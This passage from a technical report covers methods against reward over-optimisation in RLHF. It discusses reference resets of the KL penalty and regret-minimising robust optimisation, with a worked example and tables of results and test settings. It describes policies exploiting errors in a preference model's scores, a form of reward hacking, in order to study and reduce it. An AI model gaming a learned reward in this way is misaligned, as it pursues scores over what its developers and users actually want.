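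Resetting too soon would lose the benefit. Ackermann and colleagues found it important to keep training after the reward had stopped rising, which makes the method slow. On general instructions, resets did not clearly improve on a fixed KL penalty. They were slightly better at 0.5 billion parameters but slightly worse at 1.5 billion and 3 billion.

A developer who uses resets still needs to measure the divergence from the original reference policy. The penalty only applies to divergence since the last reset, so it can be small even when the total divergence far exceeds the budget.

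### Hedging against regret

Wang and colleagues treat the preference model's scores as uncertain and choose a policy that would do reasonably well under any plausible correction to them. For each prompt, they assume that the absolute errors in the scores of all possible responses add up to at most δ.

Standard robust optimisation maximises the lowest true reward that such errors allow. For a policy that gives response i with probability π_i, this means maximising

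E[r] − δ·max π_i.

The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, not on which response it favours. Wang and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. They minimise the largest possible regret instead, which is the gap between the policy's true reward and that of the best policy a developer could have chosen with knowledge of the errors. The largest regret is

δ + max(r_i − δ·π_i) − E[r].

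The worst case puts the whole error on one response, which scores well but which the policy rarely gives.

Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ is 1. Standard robust optimisation gives each of the top two responses half the time. Minimising regret gives the best response 75% of the time and the second-best 25%, so it makes more use of the ranking. With a small enough δ, the policy always gives the top response, and with a very large δ, it gives all responses almost equally often.

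Wang and colleagues prove that minimising regret earns at least as much true reward as the standard method if the preference model ranks all responses correctly. Always giving the highest-scoring response would then earn even more. The theorem therefore shows which method loses less true reward by being cautious when the ranking is correct, but it doesn't show which one prevents over-optimisation.

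The exact solution can favour a bad response. In the first section's example, the preference model overrates C by five points. Even with δ = 5, which is large enough to allow for that error, minimising regret gives C 80% of the time. The calculation doesn't account for C being rare under the reference policy, which makes errors in its score harder to detect.

The practical algorithm gives a reward bonus to sampled responses that score well but are unlikely under the policy. This keeps the policy from concentrating on a single response too early. The assumed error grows with the KL divergence from the reference policy, although the objective has no KL penalty. The algorithm adds negligible computation.

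Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of robust optimisation alongside the PPO and GRPO runs described earlier, with five random seeds per method.

| Method | Highest gold reward |
|---|---|
| Minimising regret, with a growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Minimising regret, bonus only for one response | 1.17 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 |

The best version raised the peak, at a divergence of 32 nats. The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, did worse than GRPO, so the gain depends on details of the algorithm as well as the principle. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to estimate the initial δ and tune other settings. A developer without a gold model would need human judgements for this, and the advantage might be smaller.

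### What researchers tested

Only Anthropic's work on fresh comparisons had people judge the resulting policies. The other experiments used language models or checking programs as judges, and their policies had at most 3 billion parameters.

| Repair | What it changes | Tested on | Did people judge the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons, weekly | The preference model's training data | Anthropic's dialogue policies, up to 52 billion parameters | Yes, crowdworkers |
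| Fresh comparisons, four simulated rounds | Training data, and where each round starts | A 410-million-parameter policy with a gold model | No |
| Ensemble with minimum or variance penalty | How several scores become one | A 1.4-billion-parameter policy with a gold model | No |
| Probability of winning | The scale and upper limit of the reward | A 2-billion-parameter policy, judged by DeepSeek-V3 | No |
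| Gradient regularisation | The policy update | Policies with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, judged by GPT-4.1 nano or by checking answers | No |
| Reference resets | The reference in the KL penalty | Policies with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, judged by a gold model or GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Minimising regret | A bonus for high-scoring, less likely responses | A 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a gold model | No |
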